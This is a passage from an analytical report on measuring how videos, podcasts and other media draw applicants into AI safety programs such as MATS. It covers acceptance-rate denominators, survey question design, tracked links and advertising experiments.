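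This is why a single mentor's acceptance rate can be much lower than the program's. MATS's report on its winter 2023–24 program gives an overall rate of 15%, with individual mentors' rates ranging from 2.6% to 33%.

Denominators can also differ between an analysis and its summary. In summer 2026, 66 people accepted a place in one of their three favorite streams. The analysis of matching gives this as 61% of the 108 people who accepted. Its summary gives 73%, which appears to be 66 out of 90, leaving out the 18 people whose final stream was not on their list of preferences. Many of the 18 had not submitted a list. Both rates are correct for their denominators, but the summary describes 73% as a share of everyone who accepted.

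### One cohort with two acceptance rates

Ryan Kidd has put the acceptance rate for summer 2025 at 4.3% of first-stage applicants, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. *Getting into the MATS Program*, MATS's advice to applicants, says that the program selects about 4–7%. That range could just as easily come from using two denominators for one cohort as from some cohorts being more competitive than others.

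Other selection schemes have the same problem, and some handle it openly. The U.S. National Science Foundation (NSF) divides awards by the total of awards and rejections, leaving out preliminary proposals, according to its *Funding Rates*. This method is closer to the one behind Kidd's 7% than to the one behind his 4.3%. AUPO, an association of ophthalmology professors, publishes enough counts for readers to choose a denominator. In its *2025 SFMatch Results Explanations* (2025), 450 final-year students at American medical schools won a training place, or 72% of the 624 who had submitted a list of preferred programs and 68% of the 657 who had registered.

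The gap is larger at MATS because more people drop out before finishing their applications. MATS had 98 fellows in summer 2025. If they were 4.3% of first-stage applicants, about 2,280 people started an application. The selection analysis records 1,454 completed applications for that cohort, which makes the fellows 6.7% of those who finished and fits Kidd's other figure. About 800 people seem to have started an application and not finished it.

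| Cohort | Applicants | Fellows | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | about 94 (inferred from the rate) | 31 | 33% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 15% |
| Summer 2025, everyone who started | about 2,280 (inferred from the rate) | 98 | 4.3% |
| Summer 2025, completed applications | 1,454 | 98 | 6.7% |
| Summer 2026, all stage 1 applicants | 2,203 | 108 who accepted | 4.9% |

Kidd gave the 33% figure for summer 2022, the first cohort with open applications, and MATS lists 31 fellows for that program. MATS reported the winter 2023–24 figures itself.

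Between 2025 and 2026, the MATS acceptance rate either rose from 4.3% to 4.9% or fell from 6.7% to 4.9%, depending on which 2025 row is used. The first comparison is probably fairer, because the 2,203 people in 2026 include those whom MATS turned away before they could apply to a stream. In 2025, applicants had to complete both a general application and at least one stream application.

This choice also determines whether applications grew. Completed applications rose 52%, from 1,454 in summer 2025 to 2,210 in summer 2026 (including seven duplicates). But if the 2026 figure should instead be compared with the roughly 2,280 people who started an application in 2025, applications fell slightly. A video producer who saw only the 52% increase might conclude that the AI risk documentaries of 2025 had sent MATS hundreds of extra applicants, when the increase might exist only because MATS split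 its application into different stages.

### Applications and people

The selection analysis removed seven duplicate applications from the summer 2026 total, so the 2,203 applicants are all different people, but many had also applied to earlier cohorts. MATS encourages people to reapply and says it routinely accepts candidates who have applied several times.

*Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* counts 567 people who said they had applied before, which is about a quarter of the total. Mentors ranked 86 of them, or 15.2%. They ranked 102 of the 1,633 first-timers, or 6.2%. (Three people did not answer the question.)

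Returning applicants might do better because they gained experience between applications, or because they learned how to fill in the form. People who came close the first time may also be more likely to try again. The form did not ask which cohort people had applied to before or how far they had got, so the figures cannot separate these explanations or show that applying a second time doubles anyone's chances.

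In the table, about 49% of returning applicants on the empirical track reached stage 3, compared with 31% of first-timers, or 1.6 times the rate. Among applicants who reached stage 3, mentors ranked 25.9% of the returning applicants and 14.6% of the first-timers, or 1.8 times the rate. Mentors' decisions therefore widened the gap at least as much as the earlier screening did, which would be surprising if returning applicants had only become better at filling in the first form. These figures conflict with the written conclusion that most of the advantage comes from the early stages and that mentors do not see the two groups very differently.

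Reapplying makes the acceptance rate per application lower than the rate per person. Suppose 100 people apply to a program and five get in. Fifty of the other 95 reapply for the next cohort, nobody new applies, and five more get in. The program has accepted 6.7% of its 150 applications but 10% of its 100 applicants.

MATS received about 7,000 completed applications over the five cohorts from summer 2024 to summer 2026. The number of applicants must be smaller, but MATS would have to match names across cohorts to find it. This matters for measuring media because one viewer can submit several applications. If Ruth watches a documentary, fails to get into MATS twice and succeeds on the third attempt, the documentary has led to one fellow and three applications. MATS has run three cohorts a year since 2026, up from two, so people have more chances to reapply.

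Applicants can also appear more than once within a single cohort, if the totals are broken down by track.

| Track | Applied | Reached stage 3 | Ranked | Received an offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 |
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 |
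| Sum of tracks | 3,465 | 1,294 | 291 | 186 |
| Actual people | 2,203 | 804 | 189 | 126 |

The average applicant chose about 1.6 tracks. Someone who chose both empirical research and theory and received an offer from an empirical stream counts as an offer in both rows. The theory row shows 36 offers, but MATS may have offered fewer places in theory, and some of those 36 people may have had little interest in it.

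The overlap makes it risky to compare tracks, and the written comparison also misreports the table by giving the theory and compute tracks higher pass rates than the empirical track at most stages. The compute track has a lower rate at every stage, and the theory track has a higher rate only between stage 3 and a ranking (33% against 23%). Even that difference could come from empirical streams ranking people who had also chosen theory.

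### Why the acceptance rate fell

Between summer 2022 and summer 2025, the number of MATS fellows roughly tripled, from 31 to 98, while the acceptance rate fell from 33% to 4.3%. Based on Kidd's rates, the number of people who started an application grew about 24-fold.

The number of places depends mainly on money and mentors' time. In winter 2023–24, MATS could not afford to admit as many people as its mentors wanted, so its executives divided the places among the mentors. Nearly all the mentors it surveyed said an extra fellow would take time from their own research. MATS described the strongest people it rejected as generally quite talented and said it would rather risk turning away a strong applicant than admit a weak one.

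The acceptance rate can therefore change even when the applicants are the same. Before the winter 2023–24 program, MATS and its partner AI Safety Support cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which paid for about 18 more fellows. Without those places, MATS would have accepted about 45 of the 429 applicants, or 10.5% instead of 15%. MATS had heard of only one person deterred by the lower stipend.

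The number of applicants can also rise for reasons that have little to do with media. MATS shortened its application for summer 2026 and told people that most applicants finished it in one to two hours. A shorter form attracts people who are less sure they want to apply, and some of them will be good candidates. MATS also advertised the cohort on an academic mailing list whose members may never have watched a video about AI risk.

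The acceptance rate also doesn't measure the quality of the media that brought people in. If a documentary had added 500 applicants in summer 2026 and MATS had still made 126 offers, the rate would have dropped from 5.7% to 4.7%, whether the 500 were excellent researchers or people who had misunderstood what MATS does. If 30 of them had replaced weaker applicants whom MATS would otherwise have chosen, the documentary would have improved the cohort despite lowering the rate.

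The ranking rate is a better measure for this purpose. *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* prefers it to the offer rate because cohort size limits offers but not rankings. Mentors ranked 8.6% of all applicants in summer 2026. If they had ranked 15% of the applicants who came from a certain podcast, this would be some evidence that the podcast reaches suitable people. To make this comparison, MATS would have to know how each applicant had heard of the program. The number of places still affects rankings somewhat, since a mentor with room for two fellows has little reason to rank 20 people.

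Selection is also imprecise. In three earlier cohorts, applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in the ratings mentors later gave their fellows. These figures probably understate how much applications reveal, because mentors rated only the people they had accepted, who were more alike than applicants as a whole. Still, a program should not read much into small differences between sources. If two podcasts each sent MATS 40 applicants, and mentors ranked three from one and five from the other, the difference could easily be luck.

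## Asking people what brought them in

When a program asks applicants which podcast or video brought them in, the same person will truthfully give different answers to similarly worded questions.

### Three questions that sound alike

Ruth, the invented engineer from Leeds, found the MATS fellowship on the 80,000 Hours job board, so she should name the job board if MATS asks how she heard about it. If MATS asks where she first heard of AI risk, the right answer is the documentary YouTube recommended to her in January. If it asks what influenced her most, she may choose the BlueDot course, where she spent a summer discussing the subject with other people.

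MATS can use the job-board answer to decide where to advertise. A video producer cares more about where people first heard of AI risk, and a funder choosing between courses and podcasts wants to know what influenced them most. Using the answer to one of these questions to settle another can mislead. For example, if only 2% of a fellowship's applicants said they heard of it on YouTube, a funder would learn that few people find its application page through a video, but not how many people videos bring into the field.

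Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*, part of a recurring survey of people in the effective altruism movement, asked how people first heard of the movement and, separately, which factors had been important in getting them into it or changing what they did. People could give only one answer to the first question but any number to the second.

Later rounds kept both questions. Sleegers and Moss report in *EA Survey 2022* that 22.6% of respondents first heard of the movement from someone they knew and 13.5% from 80,000 Hours. But 58.0% ticked 80,000 Hours as important for getting involved, and 44.0% ticked personal contact. A funder would therefore rank friends well ahead of 80,000 Hours using only the first question, and behind it using only the second. The survey covers the whole movement, including people who work on global poverty or animal welfare, so it is only a rough guide to AI safety.

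### Tick one, tick several, or write it in

Those two questions were worded differently, and one allowed a single answer while the other allowed many. A single-choice question is easy to analyze because each person counts once and the shares add up to 100%. But if Ruth can tick only one box, the program learns nothing about the other things that helped.

The results also depend on which answers the survey offers. In the 2022 survey, 283 people chose "Other" when asked where they first heard of the movement, and staff found that 116 of them fitted a category already on the list. Adding an option can also draw answers away from similar ones. When the survey team listed the 80,000 Hours job board separately in a question about recent influences, fewer people chose the 80,000 Hours website, though the new option explained only part of the fall. Rethink Priorities concluded in 2018 that the philosopher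 Peter Singer was influential enough to need his own category. Before that, his readers and viewers were counted under books, articles and talks.

A select-all question lets Ruth tick the video, the podcast and the course. The shares then add up to far more than 100%, and because they can overlap, 40% for videos and 30% for podcasts don't mean that media reached 70% of applicants. In the 2022 survey, people ticked 3.7 factors on average, so although 58.0% of people ticked 80,000 Hours, those ticks made up only about 16% of the total. Someone could publish either number. Newcomers also tend to tick fewer boxes because they have come across fewer things, which makes them hard to compare with people who joined years ago.

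A free-text question avoids a fixed list of options, but someone has to sort the answers, and the sorting rules affect the results. In late 2020, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked 217 people to describe how they first learned about effective altruism and related ideas. Many had learned of them through a friend who recommended something to read. Staff credited the friend only if the friend had contributed a lot. If the friend had mentioned a book in passing, and the respondent had then read it and become absorbed in the subject, staff credited the book.

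Under this rule, personal contact accounted for about 26% of first exposures. The share rose to 36%, or 79 people, when staff counted every case in which another person played any part. The staff member who did the coding admitted that the distinction might be ill-advised and inconsistent. The choice matters for measuring media's influence, because about one respondent in ten can be counted under either media or personal contact.

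### The same people, asked in different ways

Open Philanthropy's survey is especially useful because staff asked the same people about influence in several ways. Most respondents did or were interested in "longtermist" work, which aims to protect the long-run future and includes reducing risks from AI. Staff first asked them to list, in their own words, what had most increased the good they expected to do, and to choose the top four factors. Later, staff gave them a list of 34 organizations, written works and meeting places, and asked how much each had helped or hindered them and which three had helped most.

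When people wrote their own answers, local effective altruism groups ranked first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours. When people worked from the list, the groups ranked fourth or seventh, depending on the measure. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second from the list, but 13th or 15th in written answers. It advised readers to mostly ignore its own ranking because it ran the survey, knew who was answering, and funded many of the other organizations on the list.

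A staff member also checked 50 respondents in detail. About 20% had named an organization, work or meeting place among their top factors, but when they worked from the list, they preferred something that had not been a top factor. The respondents were people whose careers Open Philanthropy had identified as promising, and they answered the questions in one sitting.

A list may remind people of things they had forgotten, but it may also lead them to answer an easier question, such as whether they like the organization. Staff did not know which effect was larger and recommended giving each measure about equal weight. A program that wants both kinds of answer should at least ask for free text before showing the list, so that the list doesn't influence the free-text answers.

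The share of credit that went to books, blog posts and other content also changed with the question, although the people were the same and the books much the same. When people worked from the list, content got 20–30% of the credit, organizations 60–70%, and groups and discussion forums the rest. When people named their own top factors, they could also name individuals who had helped them, and content fell to about 15% of the factors that staff could assign to a category. Those categories covered only about 38% of everything people had written down, and the rest included entries such as a supportive family or a naturally open mind. Content made up about 6% of all the factors people named (15% of 38%).

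Compulsory questions can make people abandon a survey. One reader of *Your specific attitudes towards AI safety*, a call for responses to a survey that covered people's first exposure to the subject, gave up because several mandatory questions were ambiguous or had no suitable answer. The organizers then changed some of the questions while the survey was open, which may have improved the form but made the earlier answers hard to combine with the later ones.

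### The MATS interest form

MATS asked "How did you hear about us?" on an interest form for its summer 2023 program and received 381 responses. Kidd (2023) presented the results in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* as evidence that MATS fellows generally come from the AI safety and effective altruism communities.

The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the form counted people who were interested in the program, while the claim is about people MATS admitted. Mentors choose only a small part of the pool, and they might favor people from inside or outside these communities. Kidd was also answering critics who feared that programs like MATS would draw in newcomers who might end up speeding up AI development, so he had a reason to emphasize how many people already had ties to AI safety.

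The answers also partly reflected where MATS had advertised. Kidd wrote that MATS relied mainly on word of mouth, AI safety Slack workspaces, two job boards (one run by 80,000 Hours), and the forums LessWrong and EA Forum, where people discuss AI risk and effective altruism. Someone who sees a post on LessWrong and writes "LessWrong" has answered correctly, but may have started reading the site because of a video two years earlier.

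That spring, MATS tried reaching applicants through Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos explaining AI safety research and mentioned the program on his YouTube and TikTok channels. MATS also advertised on Twitter. In a comment under *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, staff said they had expected the wider advertising to lower the average quality of applicants somewhat, but had not yet seen a massive influx from these sources. Applications were still open at the time, and the channels could have brought in a useful number of people without a massive influx. Tracked links, which record clicks from a particular video, would have measured the immediate response better than staff impressions.

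### When people joined, and who was asked

Interpreting any of these surveys requires knowing when respondents joined. Only about 2% of respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey mentioned first learning of the ideas from a podcast, compared with about 7% in the EA Survey of the same year. Open Philanthropy attributed the gap to timing, since its advisors had suggested people they already knew well, so few of the 217 respondents were recent arrivals. In the EA Survey, only 3% of those who had joined before 2017 named a podcast, close to Open Philanthropy's figure.

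In 2020, the number of people who arrived through podcasts rose sharply, mostly because of one show. Sam Harris, the host of *Making Sense*, interviewed the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, and publicly pledged to give part of his income to charity. Of the EA Survey respondents who first heard of the movement from a podcast that year, about 60% named Harris's. In a follow-up to the 2022 survey, Sleegers reviewed people's comments and found that Harris accounted for 62.6% of the podcasts mentioned.

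So a figure for "podcasts" may mostly reflect one host with a very large audience, and would be a poor guide to what a new AI safety podcast could expect. A single very successful documentary could distort the figure for "YouTube" in the same way. A program that lets people type the show's name can at least see when this happens.

The figures for books are larger. A book, article or blog post was the first contact for 13.1% of people in the 2022 EA Survey. In Open Philanthropy's survey, about twice as many people had come across the ideas through MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* as through his podcast interviews, though staff called this weak evidence because it involved so few people.

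Few respondents named videos. Even in the 2024 EA Survey, only 2% of men and 0.4% of women said they had first heard of effective altruism in a video other than a TED talk. But most respondents joined before there were many popular videos about AI risk, and *AI in Context* did not start until 2025, so none of these results can show how many people the new documentaries are bringing in.

Small samples add to the uncertainty, since 2% of 217 people is four or five people. Open Philanthropy's respondents may have been no more likely than EA Survey respondents to have first heard of the ideas in a class, although the reported shares were 4% and 2%. A reader calculated that, allowing for chance, the true share could be anywhere from 2.1% to 7.7% for Open Philanthropy's respondents and from 1.3% to 2.5% for the EA Survey's.

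Where an organizer advertises a survey can change the ranking too. Many people reach the EA Survey through a link from 80,000 Hours, and they are more likely to have discovered effective altruism through 80,000 Hours. When the survey team left them out of the 2024 results, the share who had first heard of effective altruism that way fell from 15.8% to 11.5%. The 11.5% is probably too low, because people who owe their interest to 80,000 Hours would naturally hear of the survey from it. But an AI safety survey that spreads mainly through one YouTube channel would also overstate that channel's share, probably by more.

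### Memory and fame

People often answer questions about what drew them in years after the event. In Open Philanthropy's survey, the median respondent first encountered the ideas in about 2015, five years before the survey, at age 20. Staff recorded more than one source for about 15% of respondents, in some cases because the person could not remember which had come first. Many who credited the 80,000 Hours website did not say how they had found it, and some said they no longer knew.

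People may remember an argument that influenced them more easily than where they came across it. A respondent could be sure which argument persuaded them but not know whether they heard it in a documentary or a podcast, especially if both used it. The organizer of a 70-person survey on attitudes to arguments about AI risk summed up its subject as "what converted you" in a comment on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*.

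People may also misjudge how much something mattered. Open Philanthropy suggested that people may overestimate the importance of particular events in their lives, especially less obvious ones such as a literature class that made them kinder. If so, it would be better to count only the largest influences, but staff were unsure how much they believed this. A program can reduce memory errors by asking at the first application, when applicants may have watched the video only weeks earlier. Asking early doesn't help them judge influence, though, because they can't yet say whether the course will matter more than the video.

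People are also more likely to name a memorable source, such as a podcast host or a large organization, than the newsletter editor who recommended the podcast. Among people in the 2022 EA Survey who first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours, the largest group had found the organization by searching for something like "ethical careers". Sleegers and Moss noted that some of these searches may have led people to an advertisement. Either way, their answers were counted under 80,000 Hours, not under whatever had made them want an ethical career.

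In the discussion under the same survey, a staff member at Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, said that Harris's pledge had taken a lot of work behind the scenes. Respondents who heard the episode still named the podcast, correctly. The staff member added that Giving What We Can's local chapters had become effective altruism groups in about 2017. People who attended the same sort of meeting after that would have credited a group instead, so part of the organization's decline in the survey came from the change of name.

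### Everyone named Robert Miles

In September 2025, one of two people comparing the cost-effectiveness of AI safety video channels described an informal poll of about 50 people. He asked variants of "Who is your favorite AI safety creator?" and "Which AI safety YouTubers do you watch?" Everyone named Robert Miles first, and many then named others, most often *The Cognitive Revolution* and *AI in Context*. Separately, three people told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos.

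The poll is useful evidence because it picked up something that view counts had missed. Miles has fewer views than some other channels, but the pollster took the result as a sign that he reaches the people the field most wants to attract. The pollster rated the quality of his audience three times as high as that of Rational Animations, an animation channel with more views.

The poll can't give a conversion rate, because that requires knowing how many people have watched Miles and how many of them went on to a job in AI safety. The pollster instead asked whoever seemed friendly at a shared workspace in San Francisco called Mox and a social event called Taco Tuesday, then messaged four more people, all of whom worked in AI safety. If 20 people had entered the field because of Miles, the rate would be 2% with 1,000 regular viewers and 0.02% with 100,000, but the poll didn't measure how many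 viewers he has. It also missed viewers who now live in London or who went into banking.

The questions were about whom people watch, not what changed their careers, so someone could name Miles as her favorite even if she discovered him after she started working in AI safety. The host of *The Inside View*, another channel in the comparison, objected that such questions were bound to favor Miles, who for about eight years had been almost the only person making videos about AI safety by talking to the camera. People who enjoyed Rational Animations may not think of it when asked to name a person, because a team runs it.

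The host also spotted an error in the reasoning. Even if everyone in the room watches Miles and is the kind of person the field wants, most of Miles's viewers may not be, just as most people who own running shoes are not marathon runners. The pollster replied that many of Miles's viewers had come from Computerphile, a computer science channel popular with young people who enjoy technical problems. This is a reasonable argument for his rating, but it relies on knowledge of the channel rather than on the poll.

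Counting only first answers also exaggerated the gap between Miles and the other creators. Miles got 50 out of 50, and every other creator would have got zero, including creators people named a few seconds later.

### Asking only the people who made it

Surveys of people already in the field have the same problem to a greater degree. Rose warned in *Introduction & Takeaways* that Open Philanthropy's survey data consisted mainly of success stories. The survey captured very little about people who had started moving toward longtermist work and turned away, or who might have started if things had gone differently.

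Surveys of people already in the field don't measure how many others saw the same media or were put off by it. Two podcasts could each be named by 20 AI safety researchers as what brought them in, even if one had 5,000 regular listeners and the other 500,000. Their conversion rates would then differ by a factor of 100. The larger podcast might also have annoyed a few hundred computer scientists so much that they stopped taking AI risk seriously, and they would never receive the survey. Open Philanthropy did ask respondents whether anything had hindered them, and such answers were rare, but the people most likely to give one had mostly left the field or never entered it.

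Sometimes an organizer deliberately surveys people it thinks it has helped. For one of its user surveys, 80,000 Hours invited people whose career changes it had already rated, people whose feedback staff had shared with one another, and people whom team leaders thought their programs had helped. It also put a banner on its website so others could take part. This was a sensible way to collect details of known cases, but it would be a poor way to find out whether the podcast or the website works better, because staff are likely to know more about people they have spoken to than about people who only listened.

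Surveys can include people outside the field. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* describes interviews by Vael Gates with close to 100 AI researchers, of whom only 39% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Gates was studying their opinions, but a similar study could ask which podcasts and videos people had come across, and so find some of those who watched or listened and did nothing.

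### What an acceptance rate by source can hide

A program that asks all its applicants avoids part of this problem because it also gets answers from the people it rejects, so it can calculate an acceptance rate for each source. In the invented example below, 1,000 people apply for a fellowship, the program admits 50, and each applicant gives one answer to "How did you hear about us?"

| Source named on the form | Applicants | Admitted | Acceptance rate |
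|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| Friend | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| Course or student group | 200 | 14 | 7% |
| Job board | 250 | 10 | 4% |
| Other or blank | 150 | 5 | 3.3% |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The rate for friends looks more than seven times as high as the rate for video, a difference too large to be luck. With samples of this size, the underlying rate is probably about 1% to 4% for video and about 9% to 23% for friends. A funder might reasonably ask why anyone should pay for videos.

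But the friends may have seen the video. Suppose Ruth watches it, and a month later tells a colleague, Tom, that he would be good at this kind of work. Tom applies and writes "a friend". He may never watch the video, but Ruth would not have suggested the work without it. Or Tom may have watched it a year earlier and forgotten, or remembered it but named Ruth because the form allowed only one answer.

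If 40 of the 100 applicants in the friend row had also watched the video, and these included 9 of the 15 who got in, then 340 applicants had watched it and 15 of them were admitted. Their acceptance rate would be 4.4%, and the video would have reached 30% of the new fellows instead of 12%. The course and job-board rows probably contain viewers too. (How to share the credit for someone like Tom among Ruth, the video and the job board is a separate problem.)

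Ruth also does some of the selection. She mentions the fellowship to the one colleague who seems suited to it, while YouTube recommends the video to anyone who might keep watching. Much of the 15% therefore reflects how well people judge which of their friends would suit the program. If the program responded by asking its alumni to recommend everyone they know, the rate would fall.

The low rate for video means more reading for reviewers. At two to three minutes per application, the pace BlueDot has expected of its reviewers, the 300 applicants from the video would take 10 to 15 hours to read and yield six fellows. The 100 referred by friends would take three to five hours and yield 15. This is a good reason to put clearer eligibility rules in the video's description, but the extra reading is worthwhile if the six fellows would not otherwise have applied.

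A better form would keep the free-text question about how people found the program, then ask where they first heard of AI risk, and finally ask which videos, podcasts, books and courses from a list they had watched, listened to, read or taken before applying. Tom could then write "a friend" and still tick the video. If the program kept the wording the same from one cohort to the next, it could compare applicants who had seen the video with those who had not, whatever they wrote in the box.

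## Tracked links and rises in applications after a release

Applicants forget where they heard of a program, so staff also use two methods that don't rely on memory. They can give each podcast or video its own link and count the applications that come through it, or check whether applications rise after a release. Both methods are cheap, but both can credit a podcast or video with people who would have applied anyway. Online advertisers have the same problem, and some have checked similar methods against randomized experiments on millions of people.

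### From a click to an application record

The Cognitive Revolution published its interview with Ryan Kidd on 4 January 2026, two weeks before applications closed for MATS's summer 2026 program. The show notes gave an address on the MATS website ending in "s26-tcr", apparently for summer 2026 and the podcast's initials. In his introduction, Nathan Labenz read out a shorter address ending in "tcr". Few people would find either address elsewhere, so MATS could assume that anyone who used one had come from the podcast.

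Links of this kind usually work in five steps:

1. A listener opens the address, and the program's web server records the visit.
2. The server sends the listener's browser on to the ordinary page and attaches a tag for the podcast. The tag may be part of the page's address or sit in a cookie, a small file that the browser stores.
3. The listener clicks through to the application form, which copies the tag into a hidden field.
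4. The listener submits the form, and the program's database stores the tag with the application.
5. Staff later look up how many applicants with that tag reached each stage, which gives them an acceptance rate for the podcast.

A link's tracking tag can easily be lost when a visitor moves from the website to the application form. MATS kept its summer 2026 form at a separate address from its main pages, so the website had to pass the tag to the form. If it didn't, MATS would know how many listeners had visited but not which of its 2,203 applicants were among them.

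The show notes in The Cognitive Revolution invited people to sign up to hear when MATS applications opened, although they had already opened on 16 December, as Labenz said in his introduction. A listener who followed the notes may have joined a notification list instead of applying. If MATS then emailed her a link with its own tag, her application might be attributed to the email instead of the podcast.

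Staff also have to tag their links consistently. When MATS advertised the summer program on an academic mailing list, its link had a source tag ("corpora") and a campaign tag ("s26"), but the medium tag was blank. MATS used identical tags in its reminder shortly before the deadline, so only the date of a click could show which email had prompted it. In its autumn advert, MATS set the medium tag to "mailing-list". Sorting the year's applicants by medium would put those from the autumn advert under mailing lists and those from the summer emails under "unknown", even though the source tag was the same.

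### Whom the link misses, and whom it counts anyway

Ruth, the invented engineer, found the fellowship on a job board months after hearing about MATS on a podcast, so her application would have the job board's tag. Even if she had opened the podcast's tracked link on her phone in March, she would probably fill in the form on her laptop, which has no record of that visit. If she used the same device, the cookie might have expired by autumn, or she might type "MATS fellowship" into a search engine.

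These losses vary by medium. Someone reading a newsletter at a desk can click and apply at once, but someone listening to a podcast while driving cannot. Viewers of a long documentary may leave before the presenter mentions a link. One commenter put the average viewing time of the first two *AI in Context* videos at about 10 and 13.5 minutes. A funder who compared only tracked applications would therefore tend to undervalue podcasts and long videos relative to email.

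Tracked links also count people who were about to apply anyway. Suppose Tom, Ruth's colleague, has had a half-finished MATS application open for a week. He hears Labenz mention the deadline and types in the short address because it's the quickest way back to the page. The database then attributes his application to the podcast. An episode released two weeks before a deadline probably attracts more people like him than one released when no deadline is near.

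In a hypothetical case, 30 applications have the podcast's tag, but 20 of those people would have applied without it. Another 25 people apply because of the podcast but arrive through a search engine. The podcast therefore caused 35 applications, and the count of 30 is close only because the 20 wrongly included nearly offset the 25 missed. If 28 of the 30 would have applied anyway and the link missed only two people, the count would still be 30, but the podcast would have caused four applications.

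A job board has less data, because people usually apply on the employer's own site, where the board cannot track them. 80,000 Hours can count clicks on its vacancies, but it learns of placements partly by surveying employers and expects its count of placements to be too low.

### Applications before and after a release

Comparing applications before and after a release can capture people whom a tracked link misses, such as those who search later or switch devices. But the count also includes everyone who applied for other reasons.

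Deadlines are the most obvious other cause of a rise in applications after a release, because many people apply at the last moment. MATS accepted summer 2026 applications from 16 December to 18 January, and the podcast episode came out on the 20th of those 34 days. Suppose, for illustration, that MATS received 35 applications a day until the last three days and the remaining 1,118 in those three days. The daily average would have nearly tripled, from 35 before the episode to about 103 from then on, even if nobody had listened. The days before the episode also included Christmas and New Year, when fewer people fill in forms.

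A video can also come out when applications are closed. MATS's 2026 deadlines were 18 January, 7 June and 6 September, and it planned to open the autumn round in late April. A documentary released in February could not have raised applications to MATS until that round opened, when any increase would have coincided with MATS's own announcement.

The usual way to check a rise in applications is to compare the same weeks in different years, but programs change too quickly for this to work well. MATS ran its first autumn cohort in 2026, so there was no earlier autumn to compare it with. The summer 2026 round had an earlier counterpart, but that round had a longer application form.

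The effect of a video is hard to separate from the effect of the news, because video makers choose subjects that people are already talking about. The first *AI in Context* video was about *AI 2027*, a forecast of how advanced AI might develop that had already attracted wide attention. The second was about an incident that newspapers had covered at length, in which Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". Some people who applied for a course in the following weeks would have been responding to the news, whether or not they also saw the video.

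An organization's other projects can also raise applications or sign-ups. Between 2023 and mid-2025, 80,000 Hours launched its video program, released a new version of its career guide and began publishing video interviews. A rise in newsletter sign-ups could have come from any of these. A before-and-after comparison can also make a successful video look harmful. *AI in Context* drew millions of views in 2025, but newsletter growth slowed after that year's cut in the marketing budget. Neither 80,000 Hours nor BlueDot appears to have published application or sign-up counts from before and after one of the new documentaries.

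MATS staff at first saw no massive influx of applicants after the program's 2023 promotion on Robert Miles's channels, but judging by eye is a limited way to measure a promotion's effect. A clear rise would not have proved that Miles caused it, because MATS had also stepped up its advertising to AI safety student groups for the same cohort. Miles could also have had an effect that staff didn't notice. A program with about 400 applicants, roughly what MATS received for the following winter, can expect the number to vary by around 40 either way through chance alone, so 30 extra applicants from Miles would not have stood out. At that winter's 15% acceptance rate, they would have produced four or five fellows.

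Hourly application counts would help identify what caused a rise. If applications jump within a few hours of a video's release and no email went out that day, the video is the most likely cause. But this method detects only people who apply right away, and someone deciding whether to change careers will probably take longer.

### How attribution compares with experiments

Advertisers can check their methods by randomly choosing who can see an advert and comparing the result with the estimate from ordinary tracking. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) describes a series of such experiments at eBay, which was paying search engines to show its adverts. The returns were a fraction of what non-experimental methods had suggested. Adverts triggered by searches for eBay's own name had no measurable short-term benefit, presumably because most people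 who search for "eBay" already intend to visit the site. The experimenters could not randomize individual searchers, so for part of the work they randomized across 210 regional media markets and compared how sales changed.

Similarly, if a fellowship paid for an advert above the search results for its own name, many people would click on it and a high share would apply, but most of them would have found the page without the advert.

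The evidence from Facebook is more detailed, because users log in and the company can keep each person in the same experimental group on every device. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) analyzes 15 randomized campaigns from 2015. One was a retailer's two-week campaign aimed at 25.5 million people. Facebook randomly put 70% of them in a group that could see the adverts and 30% in a group that could not. Of the people who could see the adverts, 0.045% bought something online, compared with 0.033% of those who could not.

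Only 37% of the first group saw an advert, and the whole difference of 0.012 percentage points must have come from them. Dividing 0.012 by 0.37 shows that the adverts raised the purchase rate among these people by about 0.033 points. They bought at a rate of 0.079%, so without the adverts they would have bought at about 0.046%. The adverts therefore raised their purchases by about 73%.

Without an experiment, an analyst would have compared the purchase rate of people who saw an advert (0.079%) with that of people in the same group who did not (0.025%), and concluded that the adverts raised purchases by 216%, three times the true figure. (Gordon and colleagues give 316%, but that appears to be the first rate as a percentage of the second, not the increase.) The comparison is misleading because people who spend more time online see more adverts, and Facebook shows adverts to people it expects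 to buy.

Analysts usually try to correct for this by comparing people who are similar in age, location, online activity and so on. In that campaign, the best corrections came close to the truth. In another, the adverts raised purchases by 2.4%, but the closest estimate was 1,306%. In a third, the adverts also raised purchases by 2.4%, but most methods suggested that they had reduced them. Estimates were consistently wrong by more than a factor of three in seven of the 14 campaigns that measured purchases. Because the errors vary in size and direction, analysts cannot correct them by dividing every estimate by three.

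In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) repeated the exercise with 663 experiments, more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user and newer statistical methods. Matching compares people who saw an advert with people who were about equally likely to see it but did not. Double machine learning also predicts who would have bought anyway. The table gives the median increase for three kinds of outcome.

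| Outcome | Randomized experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

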